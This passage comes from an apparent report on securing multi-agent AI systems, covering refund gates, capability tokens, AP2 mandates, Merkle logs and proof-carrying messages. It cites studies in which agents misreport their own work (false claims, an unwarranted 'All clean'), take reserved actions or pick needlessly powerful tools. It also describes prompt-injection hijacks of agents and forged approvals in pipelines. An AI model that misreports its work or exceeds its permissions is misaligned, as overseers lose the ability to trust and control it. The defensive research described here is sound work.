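Mixing models produced the worst results. Supervised teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. Sol often left out the restriction when handing work on, but the Sol workers mostly held back anyway. Teams of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano averaged about 9%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%. A company might choose this combination to save money, and testing each model separately would not reveal the problem.

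A worker can also help with a harmful task because it doesn't see the task's purpose. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious users instead of malicious agents, so its results bear only indirectly on trust between agents. GPT-4o working alone completed 10% of harmful browser tasks. When an orchestrator split each task among two to four specialists, the team completed between 27% and 38%. Each specialist saw only a small instruction from the orchestrator, such as to fill in a form, and had little reason to refuse. A network without an orchestrator, where each agent could see the whole goal, completed 7%.

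GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. Better training can make agents less willing to carry out a harmful request that arrives in pieces. It would help less with a request that looks normal even when the agent sees all of it, such as a $120 refund that nobody approved.

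## Limiting what an authenticated agent can cause

Even if P's model fails to detect that nobody approved a $120 refund, the shop can stop the payment by making the payment tool check whether S has permission for that particular refund. The check doesn't depend on what S's message says or how P's model interprets it. A false message from S can then cause only refunds that S has permission for.

### Roles and single permissions

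Authorisation is a separate decision from authentication. Many systems make it only once, by giving an agent's name a standing role such as "may request refunds". S has the same role whether a manager approved the refund or a customer talked S into requesting it, so the payment tool can't use the role to tell these requests apart. A permission for one action, by contrast, covers one refund on one order and expires once used.

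*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several things an operator can restrict: the tools an agent sees, the use of a tool when the current step doesn't need it, the values the agent may pass to it, the amount of data it returns, and the authority a sub-agent receives. S's $100 limit restricts a value, but the permission still covers every order in the shop.

### The confused deputy

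The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident that Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and give it the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. When a customer entered BILL as the file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

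The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler contained no malicious code. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence for the directory, and it couldn't specify which one it was using for the debugging file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

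P is in a similar position. It can pay any refund, and S supplies the order and the amount as text. If P's tool checks only that P may make payments, S can use P to exceed S's own $100 limit.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a confused deputy in procurement. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Because a trusted agent carried out each action under its own identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

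Narrower permissions would have helped the organisation. If the agent could have approved only the invoice it was working on, the attacker would have gained control of only that invoice. Stronger authentication would not have helped, because the agent was already correctly identified in the logs.

### Capabilities and narrowing delegation

Hardy's solution replaced file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it one for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass BILL to the compiler as the debugging file.

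The sentence "a manager has approved this refund" is like the name BILL, because S can write it without having the permission. A capability for the refund would be a grant that the manager signs and S attaches to its request. An operating system can keep capabilities where programs cannot alter them, while between machines the signature lets the recipient detect any alteration.

A holder may also pass a capability on, but only in an equal or narrower form. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give an exact rule for AI agents. Suppose a parent token allows action *a* on resource *r*, for at most *b* calls, until time *e*, with up to *d* further handovers. A child token, marked with primes, is valid only if

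```
a′ = a,   r′ = r,   b′ ≤ b,   e′ ≤ e,   d′ < d
```

Each handover reduces *d*, so the chain must end, and no token in it can allow more than the first one did. But by itself, the condition on *b* limits each child separately. A parent with one call left could give one call to each of three children, unless the operator counts all their calls against the parent's budget.

Capabilities also let an operator set different limits for agents on the same job. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) criticises coding agents that work under a single policy for the whole task, because such a policy can't give two agents different authority.

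### A manager's grant for order 81

Suppose the shop owes a customer $120 on order 81, and a manager signs this grant:

```
holder:       support agent S
action:       refund
order:        81
limit:        $200 in total
valid:        10:00 to 11:00
delegation:   none
```

S signs its refund request, attaches the grant and sends both to P, which forwards them to the payment tool. P only carries S's request, so S has not delegated anything to it. The tool gate in front of the payment system then applies this rule:

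```
Refuse unless all of these are true:
  a current manager's key signed the grant, and nobody has revoked it
  the holder named in the grant signed the request
  request.action = grant.action  and  request.order = grant.order
  grant.start ≤ now < grant.end
  0 < request.amount ≤ grant.limit − total already paid under the grant
  the gate has not accepted this request before
Otherwise record the amount and pay.
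```

The gate must check the total and record the new amount as one step. If it checked two requests for $120 before recording either, it would pay $240.

Now suppose a customer's email hijacks S, and S makes these requests in order:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| $500 on order 81 at 10:15 | Refused, because it exceeds the limit |
| $120 on order 81 at 10:20 | Paid |
| Another $120 on order 81 at 10:30 | Refused, because only $80 remains |
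| $80 on order 82 at 10:35, using this grant | Refused, because the grant covers order 81 |
| $80 on order 81 at 10:40, signed by a sub-agent | Refused, because the sub-agent is not the holder |
| $80 on order 81 at 11:05 | Refused, because the grant has expired |

No wording in S's message changes any of these results. S's standing role is a weaker point because the shop lets S request refunds of up to $100 without a manager, so a hijacked S could split $500 into five requests of $100. To prevent this, the gate must also count every refund on an order, and probably every refund S requests in a day. The grant also doesn't specify where the money goes. The payment tool should send it only to the card that paid for the order, or S could name an attacker's account.

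### Covering every path to the tool

A gate works only if every payment passes through it. If P can run commands and its runtime keeps the payment company's access key in a settings file, a hijacked P could call the payment company directly.

Developers may also wrongly assume that their software already has a gate. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools or actions an agent can use. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

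In a demonstration with a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to replace the shop's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. A gate called ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the result applies to the toolkits' defaults.

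ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks in its test suite. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. But these attacks had already exposed a bug in an earlier version. That version rejected any amount greater than the limit but accepted NaN ("not a number"), because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A gate can have bugs like any other software, though engineers can find and fix them.

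The gate's rules must also come from outside the model. If P's model could add an account to the approved list, the same email that made it propose a bad payment could make it approve the account first. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes any rule that comes from model output, even indirectly.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes similar recommendations for coding agents. Checks should cover network access, the delay between approving a command and running it, and any tokens the agent holds for remote services. A separate service should issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that P's runtime would hold no permanent payment key for an attacker to use.

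### AGENTCAP

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a gate that issues a new capability for each tool call. In their November 2026 system, a call goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call and declares a purpose from a fixed list, such as "pay_bill".
2. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, applies the operator's rules. It checks that the purpose suits the tool, that the agent has the required earlier permissions, and that the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and sending messages outside.
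3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token. In the example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.
4. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The model could declare a false purpose, so the system uses the declaration only to restrict the token. A stronger check examines where values come from. The operator can mark a value, such as a payment's recipient, as sensitive, and the engine rejects a sensitive value if its only support comes from untrusted text. A recipient in the user's instructions therefore passes, but one that appears only in a retrieved document fails. Refusals also lower an agent's trust score. With the default settings, an agent loses permission to change anything after two refusals and all its permissions after three.

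Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 949 attacked versions of them. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and the researchers added 51 clean ones.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Fall in completion of clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
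| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The system stopped most attacks with a modest loss of tasks. The losses in the last column are three and seven tasks out of 97, and two and one out of 51. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

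Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant only to change the agent's written reply, which a gate on tools cannot prevent. In the others, the attacker chose a value that the policy did not protect, or supplied one through a field that the researchers had not labelled as untrusted. Both are gaps in the policy, and any operator could leave similar ones.

The tests probably make writing a policy look easier than it is. The researchers wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then finalized it before running the attacks. But an operator doesn't have a complete list of what users will ask for. The researchers also haven't yet tested attackers who study the policy and adapt to it.

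### A pipeline with a compromised validator

AGENTCAP's tests used models that hostile text might mislead. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, September 2026) goes further and puts one agent entirely under the attacker's control. In its pipeline, a Supervisor passes each task along, a Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator reviews the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator use the language model Gemma 4.

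Before acting, the Executor checks that the Validator's approval comes with a signed, single-use token bound to the task. It also checks that a separate policy allows the action on that resource, without relying on the Validator's judgement.

The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. They replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval every time without calling the model. The routine had the signing secret, so its tokens were valid. With both checks off, the Executor carried out every unsafe action. With both on, it carried out none, despite the forged approvals.

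Safin and colleagues then turned on one check at a time. The token check alone gave the same result as no checks, because the attacker could sign valid tokens. The policy check alone gave the same result as using both checks. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The token check could still stop an attacker who lacks the secret, but they did not test that case.

The 0% result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the main policy copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks. They repeated the test with a policy written without those labels, and again no unsafe action got through, but the same group had written both the policy and the tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a correct policy can contain a compromised reviewer, but not how hard it is to write such a policy.

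Safin and colleagues also tried a milder attack, in which the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery also led it to block 49.1% of the safe ones. Both of the Executor's checks were in place, but they can't restore a task that an earlier agent has blocked. When Safin and colleagues added a step in which the model deletes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary, the share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor refused them. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so a subtler forgery might be harder to delete.

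### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced for shopping agents, uses signed grants called mandates. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. If the user is present, they approve the finished basket and its price. Otherwise, they approve an "open" mandate in advance, with constraints such as a price range or a list of permitted sellers. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one basket, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the constraints.

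An open mandate is much like the manager's grant for order 81. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the mandate's constraints to limit the damage. The mandates catch some false claims too, such as a basket that differs from the one the user approved.

AP2 limits repeated spending less strictly than the refund gate does. Its rule against signing overlapping purchases under one open mandate applies to the non-deterministic part of the shopping agent, which relies on a language model. Payment companies may reject such purchases but don't have to. The refund gate keeps its own total, so its limit doesn't depend on what S's model does. AP2 also defers the question of delegation from one shopping agent to another.

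### Harm within the limits

A hijacked S could use the manager's grant to ask for $200 when the customer is due only $120, and the gate would pay. The grant's $200 limit caps the loss on order 81 at $80. The manager could have set the limit at $120, but setting an exact limit requires someone to already know the right amount.

Shopping agents face the same problem when they choose what to buy. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had a merchant falsely claim that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. An agent running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. The basket matched the merchant's listing, so it passed every AP2 check. Such claims misled one model from another company only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that training can help. A budget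 in the mandate would cap the user's loss, but the agent could still pick the wrong product within it.

Operators can also leave the limits too wide or fail to set any. Louck and colleagues found that the sample AP2 agent for purchases with the user present sets no constraints, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT team.

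The person who signs a grant may be deceived as well. In AP2, the shopping agent prepares the mandate that the user approves. The protocol requires a trusted screen, with no language model behind it, to show the terms and obtain consent. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists faithful display as one of the protocol's security requirements. It also concludes that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker may have manipulated the information it was based on.

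The shop's manager relies on similar information. A trusted screen can accurately show "order 81, up to $200", but the manager may be approving the refund because S reported that the goods arrived broken. If the customer lied to S, the manager signs a real grant for an undeserved refund, and the gate, working as designed, pays it.

### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions are useful only if someone can predict what an agent will need, which is hard for many tasks. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this difficulty using 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it required, out of a possible 15. Noyan compared how well a small model trained for this purpose and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted those permissions from the task descriptions, using 100 tasks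 held back for testing.

| Classifier | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they did not need |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a model would be fit for real use only if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and had a precision of at least 90%. Neither model met this standard at any setting. A larger model might do better, but both models also read a description that an attacker may be able to influence, and a false description would lead them to grant too much.

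The security gain was still large. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared the total with that of giving every agent every permission. Limiting each department to its usual permissions removed 27.9% of the risk, and adding the small model raised the reduction to 84.4%. This figure somewhat overstates the gain because it also counts the removal of permissions that the tasks needed.

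*PRISM* (2026) tested which tools each role needs by removing them and checking whether agents could still finish their tasks. This cut permissions per role by 78.3% and reduced the damage an agent could cause from 100% to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks under these limits, although some failures may have had other causes.

Rules based on predictions of what a task will require can interfere even more with legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task. It stopped about as many attacks on GPT-4o as AGENTCAP did, but agents completed only 68.0% of clean tasks with it, compared with 78.4% with AGENTCAP. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls.

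Letting agents choose their own level of access is unlikely to solve the problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. If the gate ends the task, the customer gets no refund. If it sends the request to a manager, the customer waits and the manager has another decision to make, perhaps less carefully than the last. Refunds are fairly easy to limit in advance, because the manager knows the order, the recipient and usually the amount before signing. A coding agent investigating a crash is harder to limit, because it can't list the files it will need until it has read some of them.

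## Messages that carry evidence for their claims

A gate can block a refund that no manager has signed, but the manager may have signed because S reported that the goods arrived broken. Agents also act on reports that no grant covers, such as "the tests passed" or "I have already refunded this order". P could check such a report if someone other than S had recorded what happened.

An outside record can expose an agent's false claims about its work. One part of *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build and modify other agents, compared the modified agents' claims about their work with logs of its actual effects. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, the logs contradicted at least one claim. One agent said it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied the change.

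### Self-reported and independently recorded results

A result is self-reported if the agent's own process wrote it down, even if it is signed. It is independently recorded if a program outside the agent's control observed the action and wrote down what happened.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a teaching example. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window before one email. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. The log of the server that issues permissions contains no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's claim, although the agent's log seemed to support it. Zhao calls the email's status undecidable if the server's log for that hour is lost.

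### Merkle logs and transparency services

Whoever keeps an independent record could still edit it later. An append-only Merkle log makes such edits detectable. The log's operator computes a hash of each record, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four records and a hash function *H*, this gives:

```
h1 = H(0, r1)   h2 = H(0, r2)   h3 = H(0, r3)   h4 = H(0, r4)
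a  = H(1, h1, h2)               b  = H(1, h3, h4)
root = H(1, a, b)
```

The operator signs the root and the number of records, which together form a checkpoint. To prove that *r3* is in the log, a sender supplies *r3* and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes *h4* and *a*. The receiver computes *h3*, *b* and the root, and compares the root with the signed one. For a log of *n* records, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, which is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million records. The labels 0 and 1 prevent an attacker from passing off an intermediate hash as a record.

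If the operator edits an old record, the root no longer matches the checkpoints that other people hold. The operator could also show different people different versions of the log. Independent witnesses can expose this by countersigning a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the ones they have already seen.

Web security already depends on such logs. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public Merkle logs and now protects billions of them (*Right to History*, 2026). If a certificate authority issued an attacker a certificate in S's name, S's operator could find it in the logs.

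*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) is a standard that extends the idea to any signed statement about a product, mainly software. The approach is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own registration rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.

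Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". If S registers the sentence "a manager has approved this refund", the receipt proves that S made the claim but gives P no evidence that a manager approved the refund. The receipt is still useful because S's operator cannot quietly delete the statement afterwards, and auditors can compare it with S's other statements. However, an issuer can choose to register only some of its statements.

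### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Bravish Ghosh's *PCM*, from October 2026, adds rules that connect a claim to the records that would support it. In Proof-Carrying Messages, a request goes through these steps:

1. Before S uses a tool, its runtime submits the call to a signing service that S cannot control. The service might run on another machine, for example. It decides whether to allow the call, asks a person if the shop's policy requires it, and records each step in a Merkle log that S cannot write to.
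2. If the result matters, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signing service. If S's own runtime runs the tool, the service marks the result as self-reported. It chooses the mark by checking who sent the result, so S can't change it by writing "independently recorded" in its report.
3. S writes its message and attaches to each claim the log records that support it, with their inclusion proofs and a checkpoint.
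4. The signing service checks that S is writing in its own name. It then adds the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message, including the evidence.
5. P's runtime checks the signature, the nonce, the proofs and the records with public keys that the shop has chosen to trust. It doesn't need to contact S or the signing service.

The first version covers four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a web host, and that it wrote a file. P's runtime gives each claim one of three results:

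- **Proven** means that the evidence is valid and a record that the agent did not write supports the claim.
- **Unproven** means that the claim has no evidence, has only the agent's self-report, or has evidence of something weaker, such as an attempt to connect to a host.
- **Failed** means that the evidence is invalid, that it doesn't support the claim, or that the claim itself is badly formed.

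P's runtime rejects the message if any claim fails. It accepts the message outright only if everything it requires is proven. Otherwise it returns "accept-unproven", which means P should treat the unproven part as only S's assertion.

Genuine evidence can still fail to support a claim. The command `pytest || true` runs a set of tests but reports success whether or not they pass. An honest executor could run it and truthfully record a success, so the rules disallow any claim based on it.

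### The manager's approval as three records

Ghosh uses a refund of $120 on order 81 as the main example. S first asks for a grant, like the one described earlier, that allows refunds of up to $200 on this order for one hour. The log then contains these records, numbered by their position:

```
3  decision   S asked for this grant; policy says to ask a person
4  request    the signing service asks the manager about decision 3
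5  approval   the manager answers "approve" to request 4
```

S attaches the grant and all three records to its refund request. P's runtime checks that the approval answers the request, that the request refers to the decision, and that this approval produced the attached grant. It also checks that $120 on order 81 is within the grant's limits.

The approval record is not enough by itself, because agents choose the names of their own calls. S could give a harmless file-reading call the name "refund-81-approved", get the manager to approve it, and present the approval as permission to pay. An early draft of the protocol accepted this. The sender must also ask P's runtime to check that the approval covers the current request. Without that check, S could use a manager's approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50.

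| What S sends | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $120 on order 81, with the grant and the three records | Accept |
| The same, plus a claim that the refund tests passed, without evidence | Accept-unproven |
| $120 on order 81, with one attached record altered | Reject |
| $500 on order 81, with the same grant | Reject |
| A claim that the manager approved, with no grant and no records | Accept-unproven, or reject if the shop requires a grant |

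The last row is the case where a customer wrote "your manager has already agreed to this" and S believed it.

### 712 lies and seven kinds of receiver

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages. The test commands, web requests and file writes behind them really ran, and test accounts answered the requests for approval. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened, independently of the verifier's output. The messages included 712 lies in 16 classes. Some described an event that never happened or presented a failed test as a pass. Others used another agent's records, replayed an old message, widened a grant or disguised the name of a web host.

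The table gives the number of lies that each kind of receiver accepted.

| Receiver | Lies accepted | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | Nothing |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | Nothing |
| uAgents | 702 | 10 replays |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | 682 | 30 replays |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | 162 lies, through missing or invalid evidence |
| AP2 mandates | 504 | 208 lies, almost all about grants and approvals |
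| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 | Everything except out-of-date evidence |

A signed Agent Card caught nothing because it identifies the sender, and here the sender was lying. The messages were unsigned. In uAgents, an agent framework from Fetch.ai, the sender's signature covers both the message and its intended recipient. This caught the 10 replays sent to the wrong recipient. The other 40 passed because the receiver keeps no list of used nonces.

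The receiver used RFC 9421, the HTTP signing standard described earlier, with a five-minute time limit and a list of used nonces. It caught the 30 of 50 replays that had a nonce it had already seen, were meant for another recipient or arrived too late. It missed 10 because it kept the list in memory and lost it in a restart, and another 10 because it did not set an earliest acceptable timestamp for each sender. Under Ghosh's protocol, a receiver that drops an old nonce to save memory also stops accepting messages from that sender that are as old as the dropped nonce. With RFC 9421, the receiver caught no lies about content, because the sender could sign those with its own key.

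Checking SCITT receipts caught all 48 proofs that belonged to a different log or checkpoint, and 45 of 66 messages with edited records. It didn't catch claims that were attached to genuine records but not supported by them. If S attached a real record of a failed test and said the test had passed, the receipt was still valid. AP2 caught most lies about authority, but none of the 450 about tests, hosts and files, because its mandates don't cover those subjects. A receiver that applied the AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 checks together still accepted 365 lies.

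Ghosh's protocol rejected 626 of the 712 lies and marked 76 as unproven, but unproven messages still reach the receiver. If P acted on every message that its runtime did not reject, it would act on 86 of the lies, or 12%. Labels can affect models unpredictably, as Nemotron's reaction to irrelevant metadata showed, so the payment tool itself should refuse unproven claims when money depends on them.

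### The cost to honest senders

Of 83 honest messages, the protocol accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. The senders of the 12 cited a real approval but did not ask the verifier to check that it covered the request, so they could correct their messages and try again. The 2 rejected messages came from agents that had reached a web host and received a "page not found" reply. The executor recorded the reply as an error, so the verifier treated the claim as false. Every other receiver in the table accepted all 83, except AP2, which accepted 67.

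The protocol did worse on true messages in unusual formats. The benchmark contained 35 with oddly written addresses, file names or numbers, and the protocol accepted only 5 of them. It rejected 18, some merely for writing a whole number as "12000.0". The protocol is strict because two programs may interpret the same odd address differently, and an attacker can exploit the difference. A sender that follows the specification would avoid most of these rejections.

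A message with one claim takes only about a millisecond to verify. It is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. The sender may have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that includes its latest records.

### How much the benchmark shows

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, including the list of ways to lie. The competing systems in the table are models that Ghosh wrote from their specifications, not the actual software, and Ghosh added them after seeing the first results. The 450 lies about tests, hosts and files make AP2 look worse than it would when used for shopping. The AP2 model caught 132 of the 153 lies about approvals, but it caught 63 of those only because the test data lacked values it needed.

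The benchmark also helped shape the protocol. In its first run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ten involved outdated evidence, seven exploited an ambiguous way of writing internet addresses, and six cited approvals of a smaller or different request. Ghosh fixed the last two problems, added 47 messages and ran the test again. Finding such faults is a good use of a benchmark, but the final score comes largely from cases Ghosh had already studied, so it is weaker evidence about lies that nobody has thought of yet.

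Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and the protocol missed two. It was supposed to accept no lies but accepted 10, and to prove at least 99% of properly supported honest claims but proved 97.4%. It met the other two targets. It did not treat a self-report as proof in any of 72 cases, and two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

The comparison between kinds of check is more reliable than the exact scores, because the mix of test messages doesn't affect what each check can expose.

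### Events that no longer hold

In all 10 accepted lies, the sender cited something that had really happened. In five, it cited a passing test run, although someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. In the other five, it cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. The protocol proves that a cited event took place, but the sender chooses which records to cite.

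A withdrawn approval causes the same problem, because the log still contains a genuine record of the approval. The first version can't revoke a grant, so it relies on expiry and limits a manager's grant to 24 hours. P can also refuse evidence older than, say, two minutes, which shortens the risky period but doesn't remove it.

Ghosh proposes that a later version require the sender to include every record from the cited event up to the present. Each record would contain a hash of the one before it, and the signing service would specify the last one, so the sender could not leave out a later failure. This would add about a kilobyte per record. The records would cover only the sender's own session, so P would still not learn that another agent had refunded the same order an hour earlier.

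Current evidence doesn't make a request wise either. The log can prove that the manager approved the refund, but not that the goods were broken. A record that the tests passed doesn't show that the tests covered anything important.

### Trust in the signing service and the recorders

P no longer has to trust S's model, but it has to trust the signing service. In the first version, one key signs messages, grants and checkpoints. Anyone who stole that key could forge a manager's approval, the resulting grant and the log records supporting both. Witnesses would make false checkpoints harder to pass off as real, but they don't countersign messages or grants.

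The executors must be honest and correctly set up too. The verifier identifies the kind of tool that ran by its name. If an operator gave a web request tool the name of a command-line tool, the verifier could accept a successful web request as proof that tests had passed.

The trade is still worthwhile inside one company. A signing service has a few fixed functions and doesn't take instructions from customers' emails, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a language model. The trade is less attractive between companies. If S belongs to a marketplace, the marketplace probably also runs the signing service, so in a dispute between them the shop would be relying on the marketplace's records.

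### Receipts from the service that did the work

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the outside service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. The receipt contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing time, not counting the delay in reaching the log.

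With such receipts, if an agent said it had refunded $686, an airline could check that claim against what the payment company signed. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt without the payment company's key. A missing receipt is harder to interpret. The log might return 10 matching receipts and withhold another 10, and the 10 the owner sees would pass every check. An agent also leaves no trace if it acts through a service that issues no receipts, and a dishonest service could sign a false one. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026, because services have little reason to take part.

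*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method that needs no help from the service. Ordinary TLS gives outsiders no proof of what the service sent, so a notary takes part in the agent's side of the connection, and the agent can't complete the session alone. The notary doesn't see the content, but signs a commitment to the exchange. The agent can then reveal selected parts and prove that they came from the service. P has to trust the notary not to collude with the agent.

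A simpler system catches mistakes before a message leaves the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime signs a receipt for every tool call and compares the model's statements with the receipts. If the model writes "five emails" and the receipt shows three, the runtime flags the answer. In a test, the system caught 91% of 1,200 planted errors and wrongly flagged 4% of 600 correct answers, though real errors may be subtler.

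Such receipts would help S's runtime stop a false report by S's model, but they would not convince P. An attacker who controls the runtime can sign false receipts, and P would need the runtime's secret key to check them. Of the answers that Basu's system labelled "fully verified", 98.7% were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool itself had returned bad data.

### Missing records and overstated conclusions

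An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the log is complete. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at the points where an agent calls a model or a tool, sends a message, writes to memory or delegates work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap, but the numbering doesn't reveal an action that bypasses all the recorders.

*Hearsay* (2026) compares the record that an agent's own runtime keeps of a run with a record kept outside it. Entries missing from the runtime's record are omissions, and entries found only there are inventions or rewrites. Software makes the comparison, because readers who had the outside record answered no better than readers without it. Those who had it mostly cited the agent's own words from it, which prove only that the agent said them.

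A complete and accurate record can still fail to support the conclusion an agent draws from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check code for faults. The agent filtered the output down to one line, which showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and then reported "All clean." That line was evidence that the check had finished, but not that it had found no errors. The paper recommends showing the evidence next to the claim so that a reader can notice any mismatch.

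Tools can mislead an honest agent in the same way. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for a model. This code may cut a list short without indicating that entries are missing. Suppose S searches the shop's records for earlier refunds and the tool returns only the first 50 entries, with no sign that there are more. S may report that nobody has refunded the order, and an independent recorder would confirm that S ran the search and received that output.

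## Checking content, its sources and the agreement of other agents

If S reports that a customer's goods arrived broken, the shop may have no record to confirm this. P's runtime can still inspect the message for signs of an attack, track which sources S used, or ask other agents whether they agree. Any of these checks can catch a bad message with a valid signature, but an attacker can get around each of them.

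### Checking the form of a message

Schema validation is the inspection that takes the least effort. A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the values each field may take. A refund schema might require an order number, an amount of up to $200, and a reason from a fixed list ("damaged", "late" or "not received"). P's runtime rejects any message that doesn't match the schema before it reaches the model.

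The fixed list also makes prompt injection harder. An attacker who controls the reason field can only choose one of three entries, whereas a free-text field would let them write instructions to P's model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of data by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers up to free text. A yes-or-no answer has no room for an instruction, but it can still be a lie. Likewise, S can write "damaged" about goods that arrived intact, and the message will pass.

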